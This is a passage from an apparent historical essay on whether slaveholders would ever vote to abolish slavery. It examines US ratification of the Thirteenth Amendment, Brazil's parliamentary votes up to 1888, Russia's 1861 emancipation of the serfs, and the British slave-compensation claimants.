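The next table adds the missing southern votes to each stage, on the assumption that the seceded states would all have voted no.

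| Stage | Actual result | Needed | With the seceded states opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, April 1864 | 38 to 6 | 30 | 38 to 28, with 44 needed |
| House, January 1865 | 119 to 56 | 117 | 119 to 114, with 156 needed |
| States, December 1865 | 27 of 36 | 27 | 19 of 36, with 27 needed |

The amendment would still have had a majority in both houses, but one well short of two-thirds. Without secession there might have been no majority either, since many northerners had been content to leave slavery alone in 1861 and the war persuaded them to support abolition.

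Ratification needed 27 states, and only 25 had stayed in the Union, so the amendment could not pass without some of the defeated states. Maryland's new legislature ratified within days, on 3 February. Kentucky's refused on 24 February, although its governor, Thomas Bramlette, later told the legislators that slavery was "irrevocably doomed" (Kentucky Legislature). New Jersey's Democratic legislature refused in March. The state ratified the following January, after Republicans had won control (Osborne).

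Eight of them had ratified by 6 December 1865, when Georgia became the 27th state. The old slaveholding electorate did not make these decisions freely. President Andrew Johnson had made clear that he expected ratification before the states returned to Congress. His terms of pardon, which decided who could vote, also excluded Confederates with more than $20,000 in taxable property unless they applied to him individually. The war had already freed most slaves in these states, so a legislator in Georgia gave up very little by voting yes.

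The Thirteenth Amendment freed the slaves in Delaware and Kentucky on the same day, although both legislatures had rejected it. Delaware ratified it in 1901, according to the National Park Service, and Kentucky in 1976.

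## How Brazil's slaveholding elite came to vote for abolition

Slaves lived in every province of Brazil, and the decision to free them belonged to a national parliament with close ties to landowners. No outside body could overrule Brazil's slaveholders as the other American states had overruled Delaware's. In May 1888 the parliament's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, voted 83 to 9 to free every slave immediately and pay the owners nothing. If the deputies were slaveholders or their agents, the vote was an exception to Smith's view that such people would hardly ever abolish slavery.

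### Owners in every province

Slave ships landed about 5.5 million Africans in Brazil between 1550 and 1866, nearly twelve times as many as in mainland North America. Bethell estimates in *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* that Brazil had between two and two and a half million slaves in the middle of the nineteenth century. Slaves made up some 30–40% of the population in the first half of the century, and 40–50% in the city of Rio de Janeiro. Both small farms and large plantations used slaves. Brazil had no equivalent of Pennsylvania, where hardly anyone owned slaves and the assembly could act against slavery on its own.

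In 1888 only about 120,000 men could vote in Brazil, less than 1% of its 13 million people. Elections were indirect until 1881, when a reform let voters choose deputies directly but limited new voters to men who could read. One seat in Recife had only about 1,500 voters in 1884.

Historians largely agree that Brazil's politicians served the slaveholding elite. *The end of slavery in Brazil* (Seyler and Silve, 2022) quotes Robert Conrad, who wrote that slaveholding landlords held much of the real power in the provinces, and Emília Viotti da Costa, who described politicians as bound to planters and merchants by patronage.

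We know much less about how many deputies owned slaves themselves. Neither Bethell nor Seyler and Silve count them or give the share of free households that owned slaves. The nearest substitute is Seyler and Silve's record of deputies' backgrounds in the 1880s. Two-thirds were lawyers by training, and only 3.3% appear as owners or businessmen. But a lawyer could own a plantation or expect to inherit one, so the true share of owners was presumably much higher.

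### How the coffee provinces bought up the slaves

Brazil needed the Atlantic trade to keep up its slave population, because slaves there had fewer children and died younger than slaves in the United States. Brazil's parliament had banned the trade in 1831, but slavers brought in at least 750,000 more people over the next two decades. In 1850 the British government let its navy seize slave ships in Brazilian ports, and Brazil began to enforce its ban. The number of slaves then fell for almost forty years.

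| Date | Slaves in Brazil |
|---|---|
| About 1850 | 2–2.5 million |
| 1866–67 | 1.7 million |
| 1872 | 1.5 million |
| 1884 | 1.25 million |
| March 1887 | 725,000 |
| March 1888 | 250,000–500,000 |

Coffee planters still wanted workers, so they bought them from other Brazilians. For two decades after 1850, sellers in the north, the north-east and to a lesser extent the south sent 5,000 to 6,000 slaves a year to the coffee provinces. The number rose to about 10,000 a year in the 1870s, when a severe drought struck the north-eastern province of Ceará. The north-east had held two-thirds of Brazil's slaves in 1822. By the end of the 1870s it held fewer than the province of Minas Gerais alone, and more than half of the country's slaves were in Minas Gerais, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo.

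Slaves also moved within provinces, from cities to the countryside and from small and medium-sized farms to large plantations. In the city of Rio de Janeiro, their share of the population fell to less than a fifth. According to figures from Conrad, slave numbers fell everywhere in Brazil between 1873 and 1882 except in three coffee districts. They rose by 5% in the coffee municipalities of Rio de Janeiro province, by 11% in São Paulo's part of the Paraíba Valley, and by 46% on the new coffee frontier to the north-west.

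Many people who had owned one or two slaves in 1850 therefore no longer had a stake in slavery, while the remaining owners had a larger one. In the example of 100 deciders, this moves Brazil from the bottom row of the table towards the top, which helps abolition if most people's convictions are weak.

### Taxes to stop the north becoming free soil

Araújo Lima, a deputy from a northern constituency, had already warned the Chamber in 1854 that Brazil would end up with "provinces with slaves, provinces without slaves", and with the kind of conflict that was then endangering the American Union.

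By the late 1870s, slaves made up less than 10% of the population in more than half of the provinces and less than 5% in more than a quarter. Planters in the coffee provinces worried that whole regions would become free soil, where fugitives could hide and abolitionists could organise. In response, around the start of 1881, the assemblies of São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Rio de Janeiro taxed slaves from other provinces so heavily that the slave trade between provinces almost stopped. Parliament banned that trade in 1885.

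The American lower South had shared this worry but kept buying slaves from Virginia. Established planters had more reason to support Brazil's taxes than the American plan to import Africans, because the taxes made slaves scarcer and so raised the value of those they already owned. The taxes hurt frontier planters who still wanted to buy slaves and northern owners who wanted to sell them.

The taxes may have weakened slavery in the north anyway. Suppose, using invented prices, that a slave was worth 500 to a northern owner at local work and that a coffee planter would have paid 1,000 for the same person. Before the taxes, abolition would have cost the owner 1,000. After the assemblies' taxes ruled out that sale, he was still a slaveholder, but abolition would have cost him only 500, so he had less reason to defend slavery.

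Three years later the northern provinces began to abolish slavery, as the planters had feared. Ceará declared all its slaves free in March 1884, after abolitionists had freed them one municipality at a time and raft fishermen had refused to carry slaves out to the steamers. Amazonas followed in July and Rio Grande do Sul, in the far south, in September. Bethell applies Smith's remark about the Quakers to these provinces, which had relatively few slaves. The remark fits Amazonas, which had 1,600 slaves, better than Rio Grande do Sul, which had 60,000, nearly three times as many as New York had in 1790.

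### The emperor and the law of 1871

The Chamber probably discussed slavery in the 1860s only because the emperor, Pedro II, insisted. It had rejected a bill in 1852 to free slaves' children and then left the subject alone for more than fifteen years. In January 1864 Pedro told his new prime minister, Zacarias de Góis e Vasconcelos, that the American Civil War obliged Brazil to think about the future of slavery. He suggested freeing slaves' children born after some later date. He wanted Brazil to act before foreigners forced it to, as Britain had forced it to end the slave trade.

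Pedro took seven years to get a law. In 1865 he asked a senator, José Antônio Pimenta Bueno, to draft one, but the cabinet gave the idea little support, citing Brazil's war with Paraguay. Pedro mentioned slavery again in his 1867 speech to parliament. The next year, anxious about the war, he appointed a prime minister who opposed abolition completely, and discussion stopped for two years. In March 1871 he finally found a Conservative, the Viscount of Rio Branco, who was willing to introduce a bill.

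Smith thought that a king might soften slavery but lacked the power to take away his nobles' slaves. Pedro could choose and dismiss prime ministers, which let him put a bill before the Chamber, but he still needed a majority of deputies to vote for it.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed the Free Womb bill, which freed children later born to enslaved women, on 28 August 1871 by 61 votes to 35. Slaveholders had sent dozens of petitions against it during the debates, and most of the 35 opponents were Conservatives voting against their own party's government. In the Senate, only four members voted against the bill, although many stayed away.

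The deputies had two reasons to accept the bill even if they cared only about owners. It was a free-birth law that cost owners little, since they could keep the children working until they were 21 or hand them over at eight in return for government bonds. It also gave owners secure title to their slaves, which they badly wanted.

The law of 1831 made Africans brought to Brazil as slaves after that date legally free, and the British government argued that their children and grandchildren were free too. The law of 1871 settled the question in the owners' favour by treating everyone then in slavery as lawful property and setting up a national register of them. This was why many politicians and slaveholders supported the law, though reluctantly. Secure title counts as a gain in the rule for one vote, and an owner whose workers had mostly arrived in the 1840s may well have gained more from it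 than he lost from the freeing of children not yet born.

### Defeats for abolition from 1880 to 1885

Joaquim Nabuco, a young Liberal deputy for Recife, had become known in 1879 for accusing the British-owned St John d'El Rey mining company of holding slaves illegally. In August 1880 he introduced a bill to end slavery by 1890 and compensate the owners. Of the 122 deputies, 38 signed a motion to decide quickly whether to debate it. The prime minister then said he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government, and only 18 deputies voted for a debate. Fourteen of them came from the north and north-east, where owners had been selling their slaves.

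Nabuco lost his seat in the first direct elections, in 1881, which left about a dozen deputies who sympathised with abolition. The movement grew quickly outside parliament. One historian counted about 230 abolitionist associations formed between 1878 and 1885.

In June 1884 the emperor intervened again and asked Manuel Pinto de Sousa Dantas, a reforming Liberal senator, to form a government and bring in a bill. Dantas proposed to free slaves when they reached 60, without paying their owners. The bill would have freed about 110,000 people, a tenth of all slaves, and another 95,000 by 1894.

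Opposition to the Dantas bill was furious, even though the slaves it would have freed, those over 60, can't have been worth much. One reason is that many owners had fraudulently registered slaves as older than they were, to make it seem that the slaves or their parents had arrived before the 1831 ban on importing slaves. These owners would have lost people with years of work left in them. The bill would also have been the first law to take living slaves from their owners without payment, and owners could expect more such laws to follow.

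The Liberals held 75 seats, 28 more than the Conservatives, but the bill lost by 59 to 52. Only four Conservatives supported it, so at least 16 Liberals must have voted against their own prime minister, Dantas. Pedro's Council of State advised him by nine votes to three not to dissolve the Chamber, but he dissolved it anyway. Although the new Chamber had an even larger Liberal majority, it defeated Dantas by 52 to 50, and the emperor refused him another election.

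Dantas's successor, José Antônio Saraiva, rewrote the bill to suit the owners. Slaves aged 60 had to work for three more years, and owners received compensation. The bill also set prices for younger slaves far above what buyers were paying. Owners would therefore receive more if the state ever bought them out, and slaves and abolitionist societies would find it harder to buy anyone's freedom. The Chamber passed the bill by 73 to 17. Fewer than 20,000 people gained their freedom under it in the first year.

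| Proposal | What owners would lose | Result in the Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 1871 | Children not yet born, after years of service | Passed, 61 to 35 |
| Nabuco's bill, 1880 | Every slave by 1890, with payment | 18 of 122 deputies voted for a debate |
| Dantas bill, 1884 | Slaves over 60, without payment | Lost, 59 to 52 |
| Dantas bill, 1885 | Slaves over 60, without payment | Lost, 52 to 50 |
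| Law of 1885 | Slaves over 60, with further service and payment | Passed, 73 to 17 |
| Law of 1888 | Every remaining slave at once, without payment | Passed, 83 to 9 |

Up to 1885, the deputies passed the bills that protected slaveholders and rejected the rest. The terms of the 1888 law were harsher on owners than those of any earlier bill.

### Flight from the plantations

The Conservatives won the election of January 1886 by a landslide, under a prime minister, the Baron of Cotegipe, who was one of the fiercest opponents of abolition. Nearly all the abolitionist Liberals lost their seats. Yet the same Chamber abolished slavery two years later. Britain had changed its electorate before it abolished slavery, and Maryland had excluded Confederate sympathisers. In Brazil the voters and nearly all the deputies stayed the same, so the deputies' reasons for voting must have changed.

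In the second half of 1887 slaves began to leave the plantations of São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Rio de Janeiro in numbers no one had seen before, though Nabuco had written in 1883 that the fate of slavery would be decided in parliament, not on plantations, in runaway camps or on city streets. Abolitionists such as Antônio Bento in São Paulo encouraged slaves to leave, arranged transport and hid them in the cities. The government had abolished flogging as a punishment for slaves in October 1886, after two men died from it, and owners had correctly predicted that plantation discipline would suffer.

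Owners could try to recover fugitives as long as the authorities would help. In October 1887 the army officers' club asked Princess Isabel, the regent, to excuse soldiers from capturing fugitives, and she agreed. Owners then tried to keep their workers by promising them freedom in exchange for up to three more years on the plantation. São Paulo's planters freed about 100,000 people in the first months of 1888.

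A simple calculation gives an idea of what this did to an owner's stake. Suppose a slave's work earns 100 a year after upkeep and could go on for twenty years, and the owner discounts future income at 10%. If he also expects a 30% chance each year of losing the slave, then the income he expects k years from now is worth only

100 × (0.7 / 1.1)^k.

Brazil's slave population fell by at least 31% in the year to March 1888. Deaths and voluntary releases account for part of this fall, so 30% is a reasonable illustration for the worst-affected plantations.

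| What the owner expects | Value of the slave |
|---|---|
| No flight, slavery continues | 851 |
| No flight, abolition in five years | 379 |
| 30% yearly chance of loss, slavery continues | 175 |
| 30% yearly chance of loss, abolition in five years | 157 |

Flight on this scale takes away about four-fifths of a slave's value to the owner, more than a law ending slavery in five years would. It also makes the date of abolition almost irrelevant. A planter who could keep his workers would fight hard for a five-year delay, but one whose workers were leaving would gain much less from it and might do better to offer wages before they left for good.

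Planters in São Paulo could also replace the people who left. The province subsidised passages for European workers, most of them Italians, and their number rose from 5,000 in 1884 to 32,000 in 1887. Antônio Prado, a leading spokesman for the coffee planters, joined Cotegipe's government in 1885. He resigned in May 1887 and by the end of the year had turned against the defenders of slavery.

In March 1888 Princess Isabel persuaded Cotegipe to resign and appointed João Alfredo Correia de Oliveira, a moderate Conservative who had earlier suggested 1922 as the date for abolition. At first he hoped to delay abolition for five years and get owners some compensation. He dropped both ideas within weeks, and the Chamber approved immediate abolition on 9 May. The Senate agreed by 46 to 6, and Isabel signed the law on 13 May.

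Eight of the nine deputies who voted against abolition represented Rio de Janeiro province. Planters there had paid high prices for slaves in recent years, were working exhausted soil, and had attracted few immigrants. Many were close to bankruptcy. Their slaves might now be worth only a fraction of the old price, but they still made up most of the planters' remaining wealth.

Brazilians who owned no slaves also had less reason to resist abolition than their counterparts in Delaware, where white voters had feared that freed slaves would become their political equals. In 1872, more than 40% of Brazil's population was already free and Black or of mixed race, and the 1881 literacy rule kept nearly all freed slaves from voting.

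### Thirteen roll calls in 122 districts

Seyler and Silve tested these explanations on the 13 recorded votes about emancipation between 1884 and 1888. They matched each deputy to one of 122 electoral districts, which gives 1,586 possible votes. Deputies actually cast 1,284 of them, and 56% of those favoured emancipation. The model is roughly

chance of a vote for emancipation = province + bill + β × slave share + μ × foreign share + controls.

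The first two terms mean that it compares deputies from the same province voting on the same bill. The controls include party, occupation, soil, literacy and distance from the coast. A separate version replaces the foreign share with a measure of how easily slaves could escape, based on *quilombos*, the settlements that runaway slaves founded in the backcountry.

Seyler and Silve's estimates changed between drafts. The table gives the estimated change in support for emancipation, in percentage points, from the 2021 draft, *Frontier planters, immigrants, and the abolition of slavery in Brazil*, and from the 2022 paper.

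| Difference between districts | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Slave share in 1872 higher by 9 points | −8.9 | −8.2 |
| The same, using instruments | −27 | −13 to −25 |
| Foreign share in 1890 higher by 4 points | +15 | +14 |
| 20 km² more quilombo land, where slavery was common | +8 | +6 |
| Nearest quilombo 29 km closer, where slavery was common | +3 | +3 |

(The first three rows use one standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically differed.)

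Deputies from districts with more slaves were less likely to support emancipation, as Smith would have expected. In the 2022 version, the few deputies whose occupation was owner or businessman were about 21 points less likely to support it than otherwise similar colleagues, which suggests personal stakes mattered too.

The large figure of 27 points comes from the use of instruments. An instrument is something that influenced where slaves or immigrants lived but should have had no other effect on how deputies voted. It helps to rule out the possibility that, say, a local dislike of slavery explains both the small number of slaves and the deputy's vote. Seyler and Silve used these:

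- For slaves, the distance to the roads that served the gold mines in the eighteenth century, combined with the areas where the Portuguese had enslaved Indigenous people in the sixteenth.
- For immigrants, the religions of the foreigners already living in each district in 1872, combined with the later growth of each religious group elsewhere in Brazil.
- For quilombos, the ruggedness of the land combined with the travel time to the provincial capital.

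They added further instruments derived statistically from the data. The results hardly changed for immigrants and quilombos. The effect grew for slaves, but the tests in the 2022 version gave no firm reason to distrust the plain regression, so 8 points is the safer figure.

The effect of immigration fits the story of São Paulo's planters, and it was larger in the south-east, at 23 points for a typical difference between districts there. Seyler and Silve add that some planters may even have expected to profit from abolition. Brazil produced most of the world's coffee, so a planter's main rivals were other Brazilians. In a textbook market with two producers, whose costs per unit are c₁ and c₂, the first one's profit is

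(a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9,

where a stands for the strength of demand. With a at 100 and both costs at 20, each earns 711. If abolition raises the first producer's cost to 24 and the second's to 32, the first earns 784 and the second 400. The first producer pays more for labour but gains because his rival suffers more. Brazil had thousands of coffee planters, and none of them could move the price alone, so this works better as an account of why São Paulo as a region might have welcomed a law that hurt Rio de Janeiro.

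The quilombo result is weaker than it looks. The 6-point figure applies to a district where half the people were slaves, which is close to the highest share anywhere (54%) and far above the average (15%). At the average share, the same coefficients give an effect of 0.3 points. The study also relies on quilombos that survived until 2020, whose locations indicate where the land made escape easy long before the 1880s. It doesn't measure flight to cities with organised help, which was most of the flight that mattered in 1887.

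The dates of the data also cause problems. The slave shares are from 1872, and slaves were sold to the coffee provinces for another decade after that. The foreign shares are from 1890, and some of those immigrants arrived after the last vote, perhaps because slavery had ended. The districts with the most foreigners were in Rio de Janeiro, apparently in the capital, where few of them would have been picking coffee. Seyler and Silve left out the 1871 vote because the Chamber then had only 42 districts, with two or three members each, so they could not check whether the same places already favoured emancipation.

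The model's greatest limitation for judging Smith's claim is that it compares deputies voting on the same bill. It can therefore explain who supported emancipation, but not why support rose from 50 deputies in 1885 to 83 in 1888. The falling number of slaves and the escapes of 1887 are better evidence about why it rose.

### Whether Brazil counts against Smith

The law of 1871 is the harder case for Smith. Brazil then had about a million and a half slaves, owners lived in every province, and planters had great influence over the deputies, who still voted to let slavery die out. Without a count of slaveholders in the Chamber, we can't be certain that they were a majority. But as in New York's Senate in 1799, many owners seem to have voted for a law that took little from them. Smith did not allow for abolition on terms this favourable to owners, or for a crown that kept sending the question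 back to parliament.

The law of 1888 is a weaker exception, though it looks more dramatic. By then slaves were less than 4% of the population, and many owners could no longer count on keeping the ones they had. The slave counts and the army's refusal to chase fugitives both came before the vote, so concluding that owners had little at stake does not repeat Smith's mistake with the Quakers, which was to infer small stakes from the abolition itself. When slaves were still valuable, the same political class had refused to debate freeing them even with ten years' notice and compensation.

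The evidence from Brazil therefore supports Smith's reasoning about property better than it supports a rule that slaveholders must be outnumbered. Masters with a lot to lose voted to keep their slaves, and most of those who voted for abolition in 1888 represented people with much less left to lose.

The slaves who walked off the plantations did much to bring about the vote for abolition, and Smith's account leaves out their influence. He expected masters who feared their slaves to make harsher laws. But in 1888, fear that the escapes would lead to a general uprising gave Brazil's politicians one more reason to abolish slavery quickly.

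## How Russia's ruler freed the serfs of his own nobility

Brazil's emperor needed the deputies' votes, but Russia had no parliament, and the tsar alone made the law. In 1861 Alexander II abolished serfdom against the wishes of most serf owners and most of his senior advisers. Russia is therefore a test of Smith's doubt that a king could take so much property from his nobles.

### Serfs and slaves

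Russian serfs were peasants whom the law tied to a noble's estate, and in practice they were not far from slaves. An owner could buy, sell or lease them, and could decide almost freely what they owed him, according to *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017). The law put some limits on selling serfs without land. Serfs owed labour on the owner's fields, or dues in cash or kind. In return, the historian David Moon explains, they could use land.

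That land made abolition harder to design than in the Americas. Field, in *Great Reforms*, writes that the government regarded it as the noble's private property, while peasants believed it was theirs because they worked it. Peasants would have found freedom without land monstrous, and nobles would have thought the same of giving the land away. An owner's stake therefore included much of his estate as well as his serfs' labour.

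Race also mattered much less. In central Russia, serfs and owners mostly shared a language and a church, and no large group of free people feared losing status if the serfs became their equals, the way white voters in Delaware did. Field adds that serfdom had no ideology. Educated nobles looked to western Europe, where serfdom had already disappeared, and nobody in Russia defended serfdom the way John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator, had defended slavery.

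### The owners and their numbers

About 22 million people were privately owned serfs, around 35% of the empire's population according to *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia*. Their share had been falling. Hoch and Augustine, in *The Tax Censuses and the Decline of the Serf Population*, report about 10.8 million male serfs in 1857–58, slightly fewer than in 1833, although the total male population had grown by 14%. They think the share fell mainly because serfs moved into other legal categories, for example when owners freed them.

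A count of the owners is harder to find. Zakharova (1991), in *The Government and the Great Reforms of the 1860s*, says that some 44,000 nobles, or 40% of all serf owners, took part in choosing the committees that discussed reform in 1858, apparently as voters. That implies about 110,000 owners with an average of 200 serfs each, compared with ten slaves for the average southern slaveholder. Holdings varied widely, and about 41,000 owners had fewer than 21 male serfs.

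Nobles made up less than 1% of the population, but they were the only class with a political organisation across the empire. The nobles of each province met in an assembly and elected a marshal to speak for them, and nobles also held most of the top posts in the government and the army. The political police reported every year on noble opinion. *The optimality of the option of abolishing serfdom in Russia* (Zakharov, Volkov and colleagues, 2021) states that these reports showed 90% of nobles were content with serfdom. A vote among Russians with any say in public affairs would almost certainly have kept serfdom.

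For sixty years the tsars had behaved much as Smith predicted. Alexander I and Nicholas I both thought serfdom wrong and improved the position of some serfs, but they ended it only in the Baltic provinces, where the landlords kept all the land. Zakharov and colleagues attribute the tsars' caution mainly to the nobility's opposition.

### From the speech of 1856 to the statute of 1861

Alexander II came to the throne in 1855, during the Crimean War. Soon after making peace, on 30 March 1856, he told the marshals of the Moscow nobility that it would be far better for the serfs' liberation to come from above than from below, but he denied in the same speech that he was planning it. A secret committee began work in January 1857. In August it reported that neither the peasants nor the government was ready, and Alexander said he was satisfied with this.

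Three months later Alexander committed himself to reform. Vladimir Nazimov, the governor-general of three north-western provinces, had pressed the local nobles to ask for permission to discuss it. Alexander replied with instructions to form a committee, and the government published them. Zakharov and colleagues think liberals at court staged the exchange, while Field describes the instructions as an incoherent by-product of an abandoned plan. Dolbilov, in *The Emancipation Reform of 1861 in Russia*, points out that the nobles in these provinces were almost all Poles, and doubts that Alexander could have begun with Russian ones. If Dolbilov's doubt is justified, Alexander was still wary of the Russian nobles.

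The government now expected nobles elsewhere to ask for committees too, but for about two months only those of Nizhny Novgorod did. Officials pressed the rest, and by early 1859 there were 46 provincial committees with 1,500 members in total. Most of them proposed to free the serfs without land, as in the Baltic provinces. This was the cheapest form of abolition for an owner, because he would keep his whole estate and could hire labourers who had nowhere else to go.

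The government had leaned the same way in the spring of 1858. But that summer peasants rioted in Estonia, where serfs had received freedom without land. General Yakov Rostovtsev, whom Alexander trusted completely, came to favour letting peasants buy their plots, and Alexander approved this in December. Most members of the Main Committee, as the secret committee was now called, objected fiercely, and he closed the discussion.

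In February 1859 Alexander gave the drafting to a new body, the Editing Commissions, under Rostovtsev. Seventeen of its 38 members came from ministries, and Rostovtsev chose the other 21. Zakharova says serf owners were a minority of the members. She may mean defenders of serfdom, because some leading members, such as Yuri Samarin, were landowners themselves. Either way, Alexander had moved the drafting from the nobility's elected committees to people who wanted abolition.

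The Commissions made little use of the nobles' own drafts. Dolbilov says that the Commissions' leaders looked down on provincial nobles and saw themselves as the only impartial mediators between nobles and peasants. Some of the nobles who objected were not defending serfdom. According to Gorskaya's *Smolensk nobility against the Government*, a group of rich and well-connected landowners in Smolensk had their own programme for abolishing it. But the reformers persuaded Alexander that their critics were really challenging his authority, and the government dismissed some marshals and exiled two of the protest's leaders.

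The draft reached the State Council, the tsar's highest advisory body, early in 1861. Its members were Alexander's friends and confidants, and they voted down each section by a large margin. But the Council could only advise, so each time Alexander endorsed the minority's opinion and made it law. He signed the statutes on 19 February 1861 (3 March in the western calendar), the day before Abraham Lincoln took office. In the accompanying manifesto, reprinted in Kimball's *Russian Peasants and Village lands*, Alexander declared that the nobility had "voluntarily renounced its right to own serfs".

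### Why the nobles could not stop him

Historians usually give four reasons for Alexander's decision and his ability to carry it out:

- Defeat by Britain, France and their allies in the Crimea convinced senior officials that Russia had fallen behind the rest of Europe.
- The war raised the total budget deficit from 52 million rubles to 307 million, which made a more productive economy look urgent.
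- Peasant protests had become about two and a half times as frequent by the late 1850s, and ministers feared a general rising.
- Nobles had mortgaged two-thirds of their serfs to the state, which made the government their main creditor.

The first three explain why Alexander might have wanted abolition, but only the debts help to explain why the nobles could not prevent it. Field rejects the usual explanations. He argues that defeat left the government poor, discredited and badly placed to challenge the nobility, and that officials thought reform more likely to cause an uprising than to prevent one. In his view, Alexander succeeded because the owners were weak. They owed the state money, had no political experience and relied on the government to keep their serfs obedient.

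Smith predicted that nobles would rise against a king who tried to take their serfs, but Russian nobles could hardly rebel against the state when they needed its soldiers to protect them from the peasants. They also expected to win without rebelling, because men who disliked the reform as much as they did held most of the top government posts.

### What the owners kept

The owners had much more success in shaping the terms. Peasants on state land had no private owner who needed compensation, and when the government extended the reform to them in 1866, it treated them more generously than it had treated former serfs. Field concludes that the government was more willing to sacrifice its own interests than those of the serf owners.

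Owners kept part of the land that serfs had farmed for their own use. The statutes set a maximum allotment for each region, and an owner could usually take back anything above it. These cuts took about 20% of the peasants' land on average, and about 40% in Novgorod province. If his peasants agreed, an owner could also give them a quarter of the maximum allotment for free and owe them no more land.

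Peasants had to pay for the rest. The price depended on their yearly dues instead of the market value of the land. It was the sum that would produce the same income at 6% interest:

price = yearly dues / 0.06.

A peasant who owed 10 rubles a year therefore had to pay about 167 rubles. The state advanced up to 80% of this to the owner, and the peasant repaid the state over 49 years. Serfs had often paid their dues partly from wages or craft work, so this price could include payment for their labour as well as their land.

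The rules also protected an owner who gave his peasants less than the maximum allotment. Outside the fertile black-earth region, peasants owed half the full dues for the first desyatina (2.7 acres) and a quarter for the second, with the remaining quarter spread over the rest of the allotment. The table assumes a maximum allotment of four desyatinas and full dues of 10 rubles.

| Allotment, in desyatinas | Yearly dues, in rubles | Price, in rubles | Price per desyatina |
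|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.00 | 167 | 42 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 146 | 49 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 125 | 63 |

An owner who handed over two desyatinas instead of four kept half the land and still got three-quarters of the money. A peasant who had farmed five desyatinas before the reform could lose one of them and owe the full 10 rubles for the other four.

The terms varied with what owners in each region valued. In the north, where the soil was poor, owners preferred cash, so peasants got larger plots at high prices. In the south, where land was valuable, owners kept more of it and peasants got smaller plots.

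Owners also had time before the changes took full effect. The existing order on the estates was to continue for up to two years. After that, peasants still owed their former owner dues or labour at a fixed rate until they began to buy their land. Alexander said he would not make owners sell while even one noble objected, and the law did not require sales throughout Russia until 1881. By then, 15% of former serfs still had no purchase contract according to Markevich and Zhuravskaya, or about a third according to Zakharov and colleagues.

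Debt had weakened the nobles against the tsar, and it also gave some of them a reason to delay these sales. The state subtracted what an owner owed from what it paid him, so a heavily indebted owner might receive almost no cash. He was better off continuing to collect dues, which were usually higher than the interest on his loan.

It is unclear how many of these terms the nobles won during the drafting. Field says the Commissions' draft became law without significant change. Zakharov and colleagues say conservatives changed it a great deal after Rostovtsev died in February 1860, with the maximum allotments falling by about a third and dues rising by 15–20%. Both may be partly right if the Commissions made most of these concessions before the Council met. At least one term, the free quarter-allotment, came from a conservative, Prince Pavel Gagarin.

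An average owner had about 100 male serfs. If each paid him 10 rubles a year, he collected 1,000 rubles in dues. If he sold on the full terms and had no debts, he received 16,667 rubles, which would earn the same 1,000 a year at 6% interest. But he lost the power to raise the dues, to punish or sell his serfs, and to make them work his fields without pay. Many owners were unhappy with the bargain, but they lost far less than they would have if their serfs and land had been taken without compensation.

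Evidence from Russia supports Smith's view that unfree labour was bad business. Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared provinces with many serfs to those with few, before and after 1861, and estimate that abolition raised grain yields by 16.5% in an average province. Their explanation is that serfs had little reason to grow more when their owner could respond by demanding more. Most owners had nevertheless wanted to keep their serfs.

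### France in 1848 and Saudi Arabia in 1962

France's parliament had debated colonial slavery for years without ending it. In February 1848 a revolution in Paris brought to power a provisional government, which on 27 April decreed freedom for about 250,000 slaves in the colonies. The government was unelected and acted a week before the new National Assembly met, so colonial slaveholders had little chance to stop it. But it left compensation to the Assembly, which voted in 1849 to pay the owners.

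Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in November 1962 as part of a reform programme announced by Crown Prince Faisal. The royal household kept slaves, so the family that made the decision was itself a slaveholder. Foreign pressure gave the family a reason to act, because President Kennedy's government, which was protecting the monarchy, wanted reforms, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was attacking the monarchy as backward. The state could also use oil money to compensate owners, which reduced their reason to resist.

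### How far Smith was right about monarchs

Alexander did what Smith said no monarch could do, but Smith was right to expect more from a king than from an assembly of masters. The owners in the State Council and the provincial committees mostly defended their property, while the tsar had less to lose and could overrule them. Smith was also right that noble opposition would restrain a king, since it had helped stop two earlier tsars who disliked serfdom from abolishing it.

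He was less successful in explaining what would make a king strong enough. He thought a king needed a powerful church as an ally, but the Russian state had confiscated the church's lands and serfs in 1764, almost a century before Alexander freed the nobles' serfs. Alexander relied on reforming officials instead, and the nobles he faced were in debt to him.

The owners had a near-monopoly of organised politics, but they could not preserve serfdom because none of their bodies had the final decision. Their political power did affect who paid for abolition. By 1900, according to Kimball, peasants were behind on their redemption payments by more than a full year's worth. Former serfs and their children owed money for their land until 1907, when the government's cancellation of the payments took effect.

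## Slaves owned through annuities, loans and company shares

By the 1830s, several thousand people in Britain had a claim on slaves in the Caribbean. Many had never been there, whereas most serf owners and Brazilian planters knew the estates they were defending. Some had inherited an annuity, some had lent a planter money, and others drew an income from a trust. Of all slaveholders in history, they were the most like a voter who owns workers through a fund. We know a good deal about them because Parliament paid them compensation when it abolished slavery.

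### The British claimants

The £20 million that Parliament voted in 1833 went only to people who applied for it. Claimants filed papers in the colonies, where officials kept registers of slaves, and a commission in London assessed the claims. *Legacies of British Slave-ownership, 1760-1880* (McClelland, 2020) describes the database that University College London built from these files. About 47,000 people claimed for some 670,000 slaves.

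Few of the claimants lived in Britain. Our Migration Story's *Slavery and the African diaspora* estimates that about 3,500 did, and that they owned half the slaves and received half the money. Harmony's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership database* gives about 3,000. If there were 3,500, the average claimant in Britain had about 96 slaves and the average claimant elsewhere had eight. So distant owners were not usually small owners, most of whom lived in the colonies.

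They also made up fewer than one in 250 of the electorate after the Reform Act, even if every man among the 3,500 could vote. They were more common among the rich. University College London stated in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, that up to 10% of British elites benefited directly from slave ownership. Britain is therefore a good place to study how distant owners behaved, but we can't learn from it what happens when most voters are owners.

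In *“Unconscious Stipendiaries of This Wicked System”?*, Young (2026) reports that women made up 40% of all claimants and 23% of those living outside the colonies. None of these women could vote for a member of Parliament.

### How a slave became somebody's income

A planter's will might leave the estate to his eldest son, £800 a year to his widow and a lump sum to each daughter. The son owned the slaves, but the income from their work went first to the widow and daughters. If he borrowed from a London merchant, the merchant also had a claim. The next generation added its own legacies and debts. Draper argues in *The Price of Emancipation* that slave ownership spread through parts of British society in this way after 1807 and became "thinner" as it spread, so that it no longer defined a person as a West Indian. He concedes that no earlier census exists to prove it.

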